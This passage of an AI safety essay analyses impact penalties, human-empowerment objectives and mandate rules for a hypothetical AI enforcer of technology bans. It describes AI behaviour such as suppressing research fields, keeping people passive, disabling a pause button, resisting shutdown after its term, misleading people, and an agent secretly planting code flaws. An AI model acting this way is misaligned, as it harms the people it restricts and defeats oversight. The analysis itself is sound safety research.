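The table assumes that closing the field makes the four goals harder for the enforcer, because AUP measures what the agent itself can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes the futures that AUP protects as "the agent's own options". An enforcer with its own laboratories and robots could close every human laboratory and still pursue all four goals as well as before. The goals would stay at 10, the penalty would be zero, and closing the field would score highest however heavily the penalty was weighted. Other researchers have tried to measure people's abilities directly.

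Distance causes a similar problem. In the comments on Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), Turner considers an AUP agent that breaks vases on the other side of the planet and concedes that the loss would never show up in the agent's calculations.

AUP gives people some indirect protection because it counts gains in the enforcer's abilities as well as losses. If weakening people makes it easier for the enforcer to get its way, its ability to pursue most goals goes up, and AUP penalises the rise. But the stronger the enforcer already is, the smaller the scaled penalty, so the protection is strongest against agents too weak to suppress anybody. Take the earlier contest formula, in which an enforcer of strength E prevails over people of strength H with probability E² / (E² + H²), and suppose that each auxiliary goal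 is worth 10 times that probability. For an enforcer only as strong as the people around it, halving their strength raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, a scaled penalty of 0.6. For an enforcer with a ten-to-one lead, the probability rises from 0.990 to 0.998 and the scaled penalty is about 0.0075, less than a third of the penalty in the table for stopping a single project.

The penalty would also miss losses and gains that cancel out. For example, closing a field could deprive the enforcer of some useful suppliers but also remove some people who might resist it, leaving it as able to achieve the same goal as before.

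Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review another loophole. A rule that stops an agent from becoming more able applies only to that agent, so the agent may be able to build a second machine that is free of the rule, or persuade a person to act for it. This works only if the agent does not control the second machine and building it incurs little penalty, but they think those conditions are fairly easy to meet. A rule against becoming less able does not have this loophole, but a very powerful agent can do a great deal of damage without losing any of its own abilities.

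AUP's penalty on gains would apply to every improvement that Neyman's night-watchman made to stay ahead of people. The night-watchman would then have much the same reason as Goertzel's Nanny to hold people back.

### Growth that the penalty doesn't see

Broad suppression does much of its harm slowly. If closing a field ended growth of 2 per cent a year, the four goals would be about 2 per cent lower after one year than they would otherwise have been, and 63 per cent lower after 50 years. An enforcer that looked only one year ahead would give the closure a scaled penalty of 0.02, slightly less than for stopping one project.

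Discounting has much the same effect as a short horizon. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues multiplied the value of a result by 0.996 for every step of delay. That is reasonable for a game of 20 steps, but if each step were a day, a result ten years away would count for less than a millionth of its value. The designers could choose a discount factor closer to 1, but the accuracy of the penalty would then depend on how well the enforcer could predict what a field of science might produce decades later.

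### Clinginess and the choice of baseline

The penalty compares the world with a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines how much of what happens counts against the enforcer. The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent was switched on. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a tiny simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer and the agent only has to reach a particular square. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so an agent that compares everything with the starting state takes the dish off the belt. On a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it usually left the dish alone. With the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or the AUP measure, the agent scored 0, because the penalty caused it to interfere.

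Researchers call an agent "clingy" if it avoids certain effects and also stops people from causing them. An agent becomes clingy when it treats people as objects and counts every change in them against itself. An enforcer with a starting-state baseline would have a reason to keep the world's technology as it was at launch. A new vaccine, whoever invented it, would change how well the enforcer could achieve many goals. A penalty meant to limit interference could therefore cause stagnation even if no technologies were banned. Naiff and Goel drop this baseline from their review, remarking that "this level of stagnation does not seem desirable in the real world".

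The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for anything people would have done anyway. But it also has a reason to undo its own work, a behaviour researchers call offsetting. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a moving belt. The vase would have broken if left there, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an enforcer that had stopped a plague would keep incurring a penalty for every survivor, because those people would have died in the baseline.

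Such an enforcer would also be clingy, meaning that it would have an incentive to restrict whatever followed from its actions. The survivors would start companies, train as engineers and invent things, none of which happens in a baseline where they are dead. The enforcer could lower its penalty by making sure they did as little as possible. One reply is that holding people in stasis is itself a huge effect, so the penalty should discourage it. That holds for people whose lives the enforcer has not touched, because they go about their business in the baseline. The reply is weaker for people who are alive only because the enforcer acted.

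The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once an action is over, its results and people's responses to them become part of the baseline, so the agent is penalised only once and has no reason to put the vase back or take the sushi. If the agent drops a vase from a tower, the breakage is already part of the baseline by the time the vase reaches the ground, so a penalty applied only then would miss it. AUP therefore works best when the agent simulates and compares the later effects of acting and not acting.

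Krakovna's forum post describes a problem that even this version has. An agent driving a car accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. It is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates, but the collision then becomes the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by braking. An enforcer that suspended all gene research during an emergency would be in the same position afterwards. The suspension would be the default, and lifting it would change the enforcer's ability to pursue many goals, so AUP would penalise it for reopening the laboratories, whereas the inaction baseline would give it a reason to reopen them.

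| Baseline | What the enforcer compares with | Likely fault in an enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world on launch day | Blocks other people's inventions |
| Inaction | A world where it never acted | Undoes its successes and restrains people it has saved |
| Stepwise inaction | Doing nothing right now | Leaves old restrictions in place |

Vika prefers the inaction baseline, combined with a task reward that the agent keeps receiving as long as the task stays done. An agent rewarded for every moment the vase is intact will not put it back, and an enforcer rewarded for every day without a banned weapon would not undo its own work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to stop an agent from undoing its work might also make it ignore other side effects. They add that an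 agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to avoid being shut down. An enforcer with a fixed term would therefore have a reason to keep operating after the term ended.

None of these baselines determines how far the enforcer should be penalised for what people do in response to it. If it is penalised for all of their responses, it has a reason to keep people passive. If it is penalised for none of them, it can get people to do what it would be penalised for doing itself. It might publish an alarming report that leads parliaments to close biology departments. Simulating people's reactions before each action narrows this loophole, because the predicted closures would count towards its penalty, but the enforcer would then favour whatever made people change least. Threats, misleading reports and honest warnings all work through other people's decisions, and nobody has found a formula that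 distinguishes them without a judgment about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### When doing nothing means disaster

These penalties measure how large an effect is and mostly ignore whether it is good. Naiff and Goel see an advantage in this, because people who disagree about an effect's value may still agree about its size. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Supporters and opponents of closing the biology departments could likewise agree that it would be a very large change. Lindner and colleagues illustrate a drawback with an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that releases a small amount of poison over one that releases a larger amount of oxygen.

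For an enforcer, the largest effect of all may be success. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for a car on a motorway, since the car will crash. It is an even worse one for a machine whose purpose is to stop catastrophes. Suppose that, in the four-goal example, doing nothing lets somebody release a plague that leaves each goal worth 1 instead of 10. The scale falls from 40 to 4, and the penalties become:

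- stop one project: (8 + 9 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 8.75
- close the field: (5 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 5

The penalty is now smaller for closing the field, because that leaves the world closer to ruin than the narrow action does. Closing the field also has the higher task reward, so no value of λ would make the enforcer choose the narrow action. Once λ exceeds 0.24, the enforcer does best by letting the plague happen. Penalising only losses would not help, because neither action makes any goal harder to achieve than the plague would. Both penalties would be zero, and the enforcer would close the field for the extra reward.

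The designers could instead use the narrowest intervention known to work as the baseline. Stopping the single project would then incur no penalty, closing the field would have a scaled penalty of 15/39, or about 0.38, and the narrow action would score higher once λ exceeded 0.52. Lindner and colleagues suggest a similar baseline, a default policy that experts know to be safe, though they warn that designing one takes time and is not always feasible. In this case, the experts would need to know how to stop each project narrowly before the penalty could help.

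The usual advice on choosing the weight also fails in the plague example. That advice is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does its job. This works well in the original example, where the enforcer starts to act when λ drops below 40 and begins with the narrow action. In the plague example, it starts to act below 0.24, and it closes the field first. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of weights can be so small that designers miss it and go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe. Naiff and Goel add that designers may not notice they have left the safe range if the agent can foresee long-term harms that they can't.

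### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 on five small grids. The agent could move in four directions or stand still, for up to 20 steps, and each grid encouraged a different mistake. The agent had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, although as few as five were enough. The table shows which agents avoided each mistake.

| Agent | Wedging a crate in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting a rescued vase back | Blocking a person's pallet |
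|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise, no lookahead | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise, with lookahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the full version passed every test. The agent with no penalty let the pallet through, while the agent with the starting-state baseline intervened to stop it, much as in the sushi restaurant. These results are good evidence that the baseline matters, but weaker evidence about how well AUP would work elsewhere, because the successful agent had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead.

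Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a much larger setting based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers score side effects by how much it disturbs green cells unrelated to its task. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from 100,000 steps of random exploration. They compared AUP with PPO, a standard training method, run with no side-effect penalty.

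| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |

AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks and lowered reward on only one. The researchers also tried a simple penalty for any difference from the starting state. It prevented more damage than AUP on two of the three tasks where little changed by itself. On the fourth task, where new cells kept appearing, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing. An economy full of inventors is much more like that fourth task. The weight on AUP's penalty mattered here as well. With a maximum weight of 0.1, AUP earned 98 per cent of PPO's reward on the easy building task with just over half the side effects,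 but at the highest weights the agent stopped moving.

### Ranked goals and adjustable weights

More recently, Nayebi (2025) tried to avoid relying on a single guessed weight. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five objectives in order of priority: defer to people, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, have little impact, and do the task. The fourth is a version of AUP for agents that are unsure what state the world is in. Each objective outweighs those below it by enough that no task reward can make up for breaching a higher one. Nayebi proves that in a simple one-round game, where the agent can act, switch itself off or wait for a person's decision, the best policy is always to wait.

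An enforcer built this way would ask a person before it closed a field. That is a real protection, but the person might be frightened enough to approve the closure. The enforcer would also ask before it stopped a plague, when people might decide too slowly. Nayebi proves that obeying people and benefiting them are logically independent, and guarantees benefit only by assuming, among other things, that the overseer reliably rejects harmful actions. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* also puts its safety condition before the task, but defines the condition by harm to the people affected instead of by the agent's own options.

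Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight adjust itself. Several overseers score each action the agent might take, and the penalty adds up how far their scores differ from those of a cautious default action. An overseer can be any scoring rule, so one of them could estimate how many vaccine trials an action would stop. This gets round AUP's concern with the agent's own abilities, as long as somebody can write a good rule. After each action the weight changes according to

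*new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)*

where the loss is between 0 and 1, the target is the average loss that the designers will tolerate, and η is the step size. With a target of 5 per cent and a step size of 0.1, one full violation raises λ by 0.095 and each clean action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 clean actions to work off one violation.

Overman and Bayati tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical choices. In one game, an AI agent with no penalty committed violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent. With a target of 10 per cent, the rate was 10.9 per cent, and the average reward fell only from 54 to 49. They also tested 300 real programming problems on which a coding agent sometimes had secret instructions to plant a security flaw. The unrestricted agent solved 29 per cent of the problems and submitted a flawed program 55 per cent of the time.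 With a target of 5 per cent, 5 per cent of its programs had planted flaws, but it solved only 14.3 per cent of the problems. Weaker AI models oversaw the agents in both experiments, which gives some reason to hope that people could supervise an enforcer more capable than they are.

An enforcer would be much harder to calibrate. Overman and Bayati assume that the default action does no harm, which is false if doing nothing allows a plague. They also say that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and plagues would be too rare to use for tuning an enforcer. The method might work better for limiting the number of harmless projects the enforcer closes, because those mistakes would be common, but the damage from them could take years to appear. The method can be used with delayed feedback, but the guaranteed limit on the average loss then rises by the delay divided by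 the number of decisions so far. If the enforcer made one decision a day and the loss from a closure took ten years to show, this addition would fall to 5 percentage points only after 200 years, which is the AI Nanny's entire term.

None of the experiments cited here gave an agent a technology to prevent, or a choice between stopping one project and shutting down a whole field. The people in the grids eat sushi, pace up and down or wait for a pallet, but they don't invent anything or change their plans when the agent interferes. Their abilities don't grow over time either, so the results don't show whether an agent under any of these penalties would allow such growth.

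A more relevant test would not be hard to build. Simulated people could climb a technology tree with a weapon at the end of one branch, while an agent tried to stop them from reaching it by blocking single steps or whole branches. Researchers could then count how many harmless technologies people still discovered under each baseline and weight. They could repeat the test with the agent further and further ahead of the people it polices.

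## Rewarding the enforcer for preserving human power

Attainable utility preservation measures only the agent's own options, so it might not penalise an enforcer for closing every human laboratory. A more direct remedy is to include human power, meaning people's ability to attain a wide range of goals they might have, in the enforcer's objective. The enforcer would need to estimate how much people could achieve if they wanted to, without having to find out what they want.

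### Empowerment

Computer scientists first measured this kind of power in simple artificial agents. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat an agent's surroundings as a noisy communication line. The agent sends a sequence of actions down the line, and its sensors pick up the results some steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of the line, meaning the most information about the actions that could reach the sensors:

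*empowerment = maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; later sensor readings)*

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that the readings reveal about the actions. An agent with four actions has 2 bits of empowerment if they reliably lead to four different readings, and none if they all lead to the same reading.

This measure counts distinguishable results, whether or not anyone could want them, and describes one agent at a time. Heitzig and Potham proposed a measure that counts goals instead and covers a whole population in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They revised the theory in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), deriving most of the formulas from explicit requirements, such as that transferring power from a stronger person to a weaker one should count as an improvement.

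### Heitzig and Potham's measure

The AI starts with one person and one goal. It estimates how likely the person would be to attain the goal if they pursued it, given how everyone else and the AI itself would behave:

*C = 1 once the person has attained the goal; until then, C = γ × the expected value of C one step later*

γ is slightly below 1, so goals that take longer count for less. The AI then combines all of a person's possible goals into individual power, in bits:

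*I = log₂(sum over goals of C²)*

Squaring C gives more weight to goals a person can reliably attain. A person who is certain to attain whichever of two goals they choose has 1 bit of power, while a person with a 50 per cent chance of attaining whichever of four goals they choose has 0 bits. The theory allows any exponent above 1, and Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice.

The next formula adds people together:

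*P = −log₂(sum over people of 2^(−ξI))*

If ξ is 1, a person who can be sure of achieving n goals adds 1/n to the sum, so someone with one such goal adds 1 and someone with a hundred adds 0.01. The sum therefore measures disempowerment, and P rises as the sum falls. A larger ξ gives more weight to the people with the least power.

The fourth formula covers the future:

*L = −log₂(average over possible futures of (sum over later moments of discount × 2^(−ηP))^ρ)*

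A higher η makes the AI more averse to uneven power over time, and a higher ρ makes it more averse to uncertainty. The calculations below set ξ, η and ρ to 1, so the AI just tries to keep expected total disempowerment low, now and later.

Finally, the AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is roughly the long-term human power that it expects to follow from the action. Under this rule, called soft maximisation, the AI usually picks the best action but sometimes picks a worse one, and a higher β makes worse choices rarer. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to strict maximisation because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that strictly maximised the measure might sacrifice them.

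### Eight goals and a ban

Suppose a person can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals, including releasing an engineered pathogen. A narrow ban removes only that goal and leaves seven, while broad suppression leaves two.

| Situation | Attainable goals | Power |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 8 | 3 bits |
| Narrow ban | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| Broad suppression | 2 | 1 bit |
| Progress without a ban | 64 | 6 bits |

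Broad suppression reduces this person's power by 2 bits, about ten times as much as the narrow ban does. If progress would have opened up 64 goals, freezing people at eight leaves them with 3 bits less power than they would have had, even though they lose nothing they already have. But an enforcer whose model of the world contained only the first eight goals would calculate no loss from the freeze.

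Designers could add human power, multiplied by a weight c, to the enforcer's reward for its task. In the earlier side-effects example, the task reward is 1.0 for stopping one project and 1.2 for closing the field. With those rewards, the enforcer prefers the narrow action once c exceeds about 0.11, and stops enforcing the ban only when c passes about 5.2. If doing nothing would let a plague leave everyone with a single goal, no value of c is high enough to make the enforcer stop, because the plague takes more power from people than the ban does. A heavy weight on human power therefore would not make the enforcer stand by during a plague, as a heavy side-effect penalty could.

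Soft maximisation is riskier for an enforcer than for a household robot. With β at 5, the value in Heitzig and Potham's experiment, an enforcer choosing between the narrow ban and broad suppression would pick suppression about once in 526 decisions. If it faced that choice every day, it would close the field about once every year and a half. With β at 10, this would happen about once in 750 years, but the enforcer would also exploit any mistake in the measure of human power more strongly.

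### How the measure can justify a ban

An objective built on human power can favor a ban, even though the ban takes an ability away from some people, because one person's ability to start a pandemic can destroy the power of many others. Suppose that 10,000 people could make the pathogen and each has eight goals. A ban that takes one goal from each of them adds 10,000 × (1/7 − 1/8), or about 179, to total disempowerment. Leaving one person with only one of eight goals adds 0.875. The ban is therefore worthwhile if it prevents this loss for more than about 204 people on average.

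The same arithmetic can favour broad suppression when targeted enforcement is unreliable. The next table uses the failure rates from the earlier example of 100 watch-points and three general closures, and assumes any failure leaves everybody with one goal. Lower numbers are better.

| Policy | Goals left if it works | Chance of failure | Expected disempowerment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 watch-points | 7 | 63% | 0.69 |
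| Three general closures | 2 | 3% | 0.51 |
| 100 watch-points with a second check | 7 | 1% | 0.15 |

Valuing human power does not rule out broad suppression. With poor monitoring, the enforcer would still choose the closures. It would do so even if the watch-points let people progress to 63 goals, because that lowers their figure only to 0.64. With good monitoring, it would choose the watch-points by a wide margin.

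The measure also limits how much risk the benefits of progress can justify. Freezing everyone safely at eight goals gives each person a disempowerment of 0.125. Progress to 64 goals is better only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 11 per cent. Even if progress gave everyone unlimited goals, the limit would be 12.5 per cent, so an enforcer with this objective would stop any progress it considered more dangerous than that, however large the benefits.

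Heitzig and Potham also suggest using the measure to constrain an AI that has some other task. In one version, the AI may act only if people's expected future is at least as good as permanently keeping their present level of power. An enforcer under this rule could not push people back from eight goals to two, but it could freeze them at eight, because that would exactly meet the condition. To prevent stagnation, the rule would have to compare the future with the growth people would otherwise have had, and designers would again have to choose a baseline.

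### Would it hold back the most capable people?

P rises whenever anyone gains power and nobody loses any, so the formula does not reward taking power from the most powerful just to make people more equal. An enforcer would gain nothing by closing a leading laboratory if the closure helped no one else.

But the formula gives very little weight to what capable people lose. Cutting a scientist from 1,024 goals to 64 adds about 0.015 to total disempowerment, while taking one goal from an ordinary person who has eight adds about 0.018. An enforcer would therefore take away 960 of the scientist's goals to save one of the ordinary person's. It would restrict advanced research for even a small gain in other people's safety. Heitzig and Potham expect something similar, writing without proof that aversion to inequality would make their AI less willing to give people the means to harm others.

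The aversion protects weak people from the enforcer. With ξ at 1, if two people can each choose between two goals, nothing the enforcer gives one of them can make up for leaving the other with no choice. That guarantee fails once two other people can gain enough. For it to hold against gains to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, and an enforcer with ξ that high would give almost no weight to anyone but the least powerful.

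The measure accounts for institutions less well than individuals because it counts only what each person can attain. When the AI estimates one person's chances, it averages other people's behaviour over all the goals they might have. Unless its model also included the habits and norms that hold a research team together, it could judge a vaccine researcher's prospects as if each colleague might be pursuing any of those goals. It would then greatly undervalue a university whose members can do far more together than alone.

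Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could also measure the power of groups. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) take a more collective approach and model decisions in terms of coalitions. They note that there are no widely accepted metrics for how far AI erodes human decision-making.

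### Which goals count, and whose

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the result, because it may divide some goals into many more variations than others. Suppose that an enforcer leaves people with two of their original goals but offers them 100 kinds of virtual entertainment, and its list counts each kind as a separate goal. Their power is then log₂ 102, or 6.7 bits, which is more than the 6 bits they would have had with 64 goals and free science.

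To avoid choosing a list of goals, Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every possible state of the world as one. The result depends on how finely the AI's model divides the world into states. They warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking.

Future technologies are especially easy to undercount. The enforcer cannot include goals that its model cannot represent, and it discounts distant ones. If the 56 extra goals in the example take 50 years to reach, a freeze appears to reduce human power by 1.8 bits instead of 3 at a discount of 1 per cent a year, and by only 0.06 bits at 5 per cent. Summing over later moments partly offsets this, since people would be closer to the new goals by then, but the enforcer discounts those moments too.

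The measure also doesn't distinguish between what people can do and what the enforcer will do for them. If anyone can get a cure by asking the enforcer, the measure counts that goal in full, even if no human has studied biology for a century.

As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose making the AI assume that it could break down at any step. A breakdown would cut people off from everything they depended on the AI for, so it would have a reason to keep them capable of managing alone. The strength of that reason depends on the assumed breakdown rate, which the designers choose. The designers could also make the AI assume that it might turn against people, which would give it a reason to limit its own power over them.

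The formulas assume a fixed population. If the enforcer added up disempowerment over whoever was alive at the time, each death would remove a term from the sum, so killing a person with little power would count as an improvement and a birth as a loss. The designers could instead keep counting everyone now alive, even after they die, and treat the dead as having almost no power. But the sum would then leave out people not yet born, who have the most to lose from a long halt. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics when an AI deals with very large groups, but do not resolve them.

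### The enforcer's model of people

All these calculations depend on a model of what people would do if they had a given goal. The AI doesn't try to learn which goals people really have, which is a problem when some of the possible goals are murderous. If releasing the pathogen is one of 64 equally weighted goals and 10,000 people are able to make it, the enforcer would expect about 156 of them to be trying to release it at any moment. The true number is probably close to zero. Because it overestimates the threat so much, the enforcer would find broad suppression far more attractive than it should.

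The designers could give the enforcer realistic estimates of what people want. Heitzig and Potham suggest combining their measure with a model of human goals that the AI updates as it learns. But the enforcer would then need the kind of knowledge about people that the measure was meant to do without.

The enforcer must also judge how competent people are. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI that decides how many options to offer somebody who makes mistakes, with each option leading to a different goal. The best number is

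*k ≈ (e^b − 1) / (ζ − 1)*

where b measures how reliably the person picks the right option, and ζ is the exponent on C, here 2. The AI would offer about 19 options if b is 3 and about six if b is 2. This seems sensible for a menu, but an enforcer that underestimated people could use the same reasoning to withhold most new technology from them for their own good.

In another toy model, the AI decides whether to leave its own off-switches working. A person has 100 bits of power while the AI is active and 90 while it is paused. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the AI usually disables a button that would destroy it, but leaves a pause button working if it thinks the chance of being paused at each step is below about one in 11. The more the AI's help is worth, the lower this limit is. An enforcer that believed it was holding off a plague every day would think its help was worth a great deal,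 so it might well disable the pause button.

Heitzig and Potham's other predictions are informal. The AI might mislead people about how others will behave if knowing the truth would leave them able to achieve less. For example, an enforcer could exaggerate how well other countries were complying with a ban. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising any gap between people's beliefs and the AI's own model. The AI might also do research that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping. The measure counts only human power, so it would not penalise the AI for widening the gap in capability.

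### What researchers have tested

The experiments so far concern assistants, mostly in tiny simulated worlds. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment without knowing the person's goal. In one test, four blocks trapped a simulated person at the centre of a grid, and only the assistant could move the blocks. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates always succeeded if the right one was among them, but succeeded in only 55 per cent of trials if it was not. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, though the person took about five steps instead of two or three.

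Du and colleagues also had people play a moon-landing game, and found that an assistant that kept the craft controllable helped them land. But when the assistant gave too much weight to empowerment, it kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing, because a hovering craft can reach more places than a landed one. An enforcer that valued people's options too highly might similarly block irreversible choices, even ones people had considered carefully.

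Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant. They trained it to write only the predictable next part of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time and deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. This is encouraging evidence from real users, but the assistant served one person at a time and could not restrict anyone.

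Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper reports one experiment with their own measure. A robot and a simulated human shared a small grid, where a locked door stood between the human and a goal the robot did not know about. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without any reward for the human's goal. Because there was only one human and nothing for the robot to forbid, the experiment could not test how the AI trades one person's power against another's or how it enforces a ban.

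*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a second person, a bystander who pursued their own goals while an assistant served a user in a five-by-five grid. For each row of the table, the researchers generated 100 random layouts and counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Assistant raises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
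|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever they got in the user's way. The empowerment assistant froze them much less, probably because it expected the bystander to move at random and planned around them. But in one layout, where the bystander started out trapped in a corner, it left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user. An enforcer that counted only some people's power could similarly leave everyone else without a technology.

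Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that valued both people's empowerment equally. They tested it in 106 layouts where the original assistant disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result. This supports counting everybody's empowerment, but we can learn little from two people in a small grid about the right weights for a whole population.

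Larger worlds make power much harder to calculate. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates an agent's empowerment from the number of skills it can carry out from its current position, which made it possible to study empowerment in Crafter, a survival game. An agent that maximised its own empowerment learned to build itself a house. An enforcer that maximised its own empowerment would have a reason to gather resources for itself, so designers would need to adapt the method to measure people's skills instead.

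Heitzig and Potham plan a companion paper on estimating their measure at larger scale and testing it. They also want independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail, and they call for trials with real people in large, safety-critical environments.

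## Writing a mandate that favours narrow enforcement

Side-effect penalties and rewards for human power both depend on a formula for something hard to measure. Those writing an enforcer's mandate could also use more familiar tools: rules on what it may do, charges for the harmless work it blocks, outside audits, and defensive technologies that make some bans unnecessary. The AI's developers would have to train it to follow the mandate, much as AI companies now train models on a written specification of how to behave, because these tools would not restrain an AI the way fines restrain a company. Neyman suggests in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* that the major powers watch this training closely enough to be sure that the AI follows the agreed specification and that nobody has built in a backdoor.

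### A closed list of outcomes

A closed list limits the ban to what it names. Goertzel's Nanny instead has an open-ended clause against any technology that might threaten its work. But a closed list of outcomes does not limit how the enforcer prevents them. An AI told only to prevent engineered pandemics could obey by closing biology departments.

The mandate could therefore add a presumption that research is allowed. The enforcer would have to show by a deadline that a particular project was likely enough to lead to a listed outcome. Otherwise the project would go ahead, much as Iraqi contracts did if they contained nothing on the Goods Review List.

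This presumption works badly when many projects in a field each carry a small risk. If 10,000 projects each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic, no single project looks dangerous enough to stop, yet the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 10 per cent. The enforcer would need a measure that applies to all 10,000, such as checking what they order. The mandate then needs a rule about how much of a burden such a general measure may impose.

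Closed lists also tend to grow. Neyman's night-watchman is meant to keep the peace, but it would also prevent "underhanded negotiation tactics", such as the United States threatening to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries signed a deal. Someone must decide which tactics count as underhanded, and Neyman suggests that the AI might simulate a panel of people and do whatever they would agree on. That would be quick, but the enforcer would be running the simulation that defines its own powers. A panel of real people would be slower but harder for the enforcer to influence.

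The list will omit dangers that nobody has thought of. A useful model for handling them is the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, which governs the restrictions that member countries impose to keep out pests and diseases. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, a country may act provisionally on what it knows, but it must seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. An enforcer could similarly suspend one new line of research for, say, 90 days while people decided whether to add it to the list. The suspension should lapse unless people renew it, because an enforcer that reviewed its own suspensions might never find the evidence sufficient.

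### The proportionality test

Courts in many countries already have a rule about how heavy a measure may be. The proportionality test began in Germany and spread to the European Court of Human Rights and to courts in Canada and South Africa, according to a paper from the Supreme Court of NSW (2024) in Australia. Judges use it to decide whether a government may interfere with a right. Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, divides it into four requirements:

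- the measure must have a legitimate aim;
- it must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim at least a little;
- it must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work equally well;
- it must strike a balance, meaning that the burden is not out of proportion to the benefit.

The enforcer could try to prevent an engineered pandemic by screening every order for synthetic DNA, or by closing every laboratory that does synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. The figures in the table are invented and assume a 1 per cent chance of such a pandemic each year if nobody did anything.

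| | Screen DNA orders | Close all the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk per year | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Loss to other people per year | $1 billion | $300 billion |
| Legitimate aim? | Yes | Yes |
| Suitable? | Yes | Yes |
| Necessary, if an alternative must work equally well? | Yes | Yes |
| Necessary, if the tolerated risk is 0.15%? | Yes | No |

Closing the laboratories passes the usual necessity test because screening leaves slightly more risk and so does not work equally well. It would pass even if the difference were a thousand times smaller. A broad measure will often have a small advantage of this kind, because ending a whole field also prevents dangers that nobody foresaw.

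Möller calls the "equally effective" wording "in some ways simplistic" and cites a British case. The armed forces dismissed gay soldiers, supposedly to avoid tension in the ranks, when they could have adopted a code of conduct instead. The code would have been far less intrusive, but probably not quite as effective at preventing tension as excluding openly gay soldiers. Canadian courts tend to deal with such cases at the necessity stage, while German courts tend to accept that the harsher measure is necessary and then decide whether it strikes a fair balance. Möller thinks the choice of stage matters less than comparing all the available policies.

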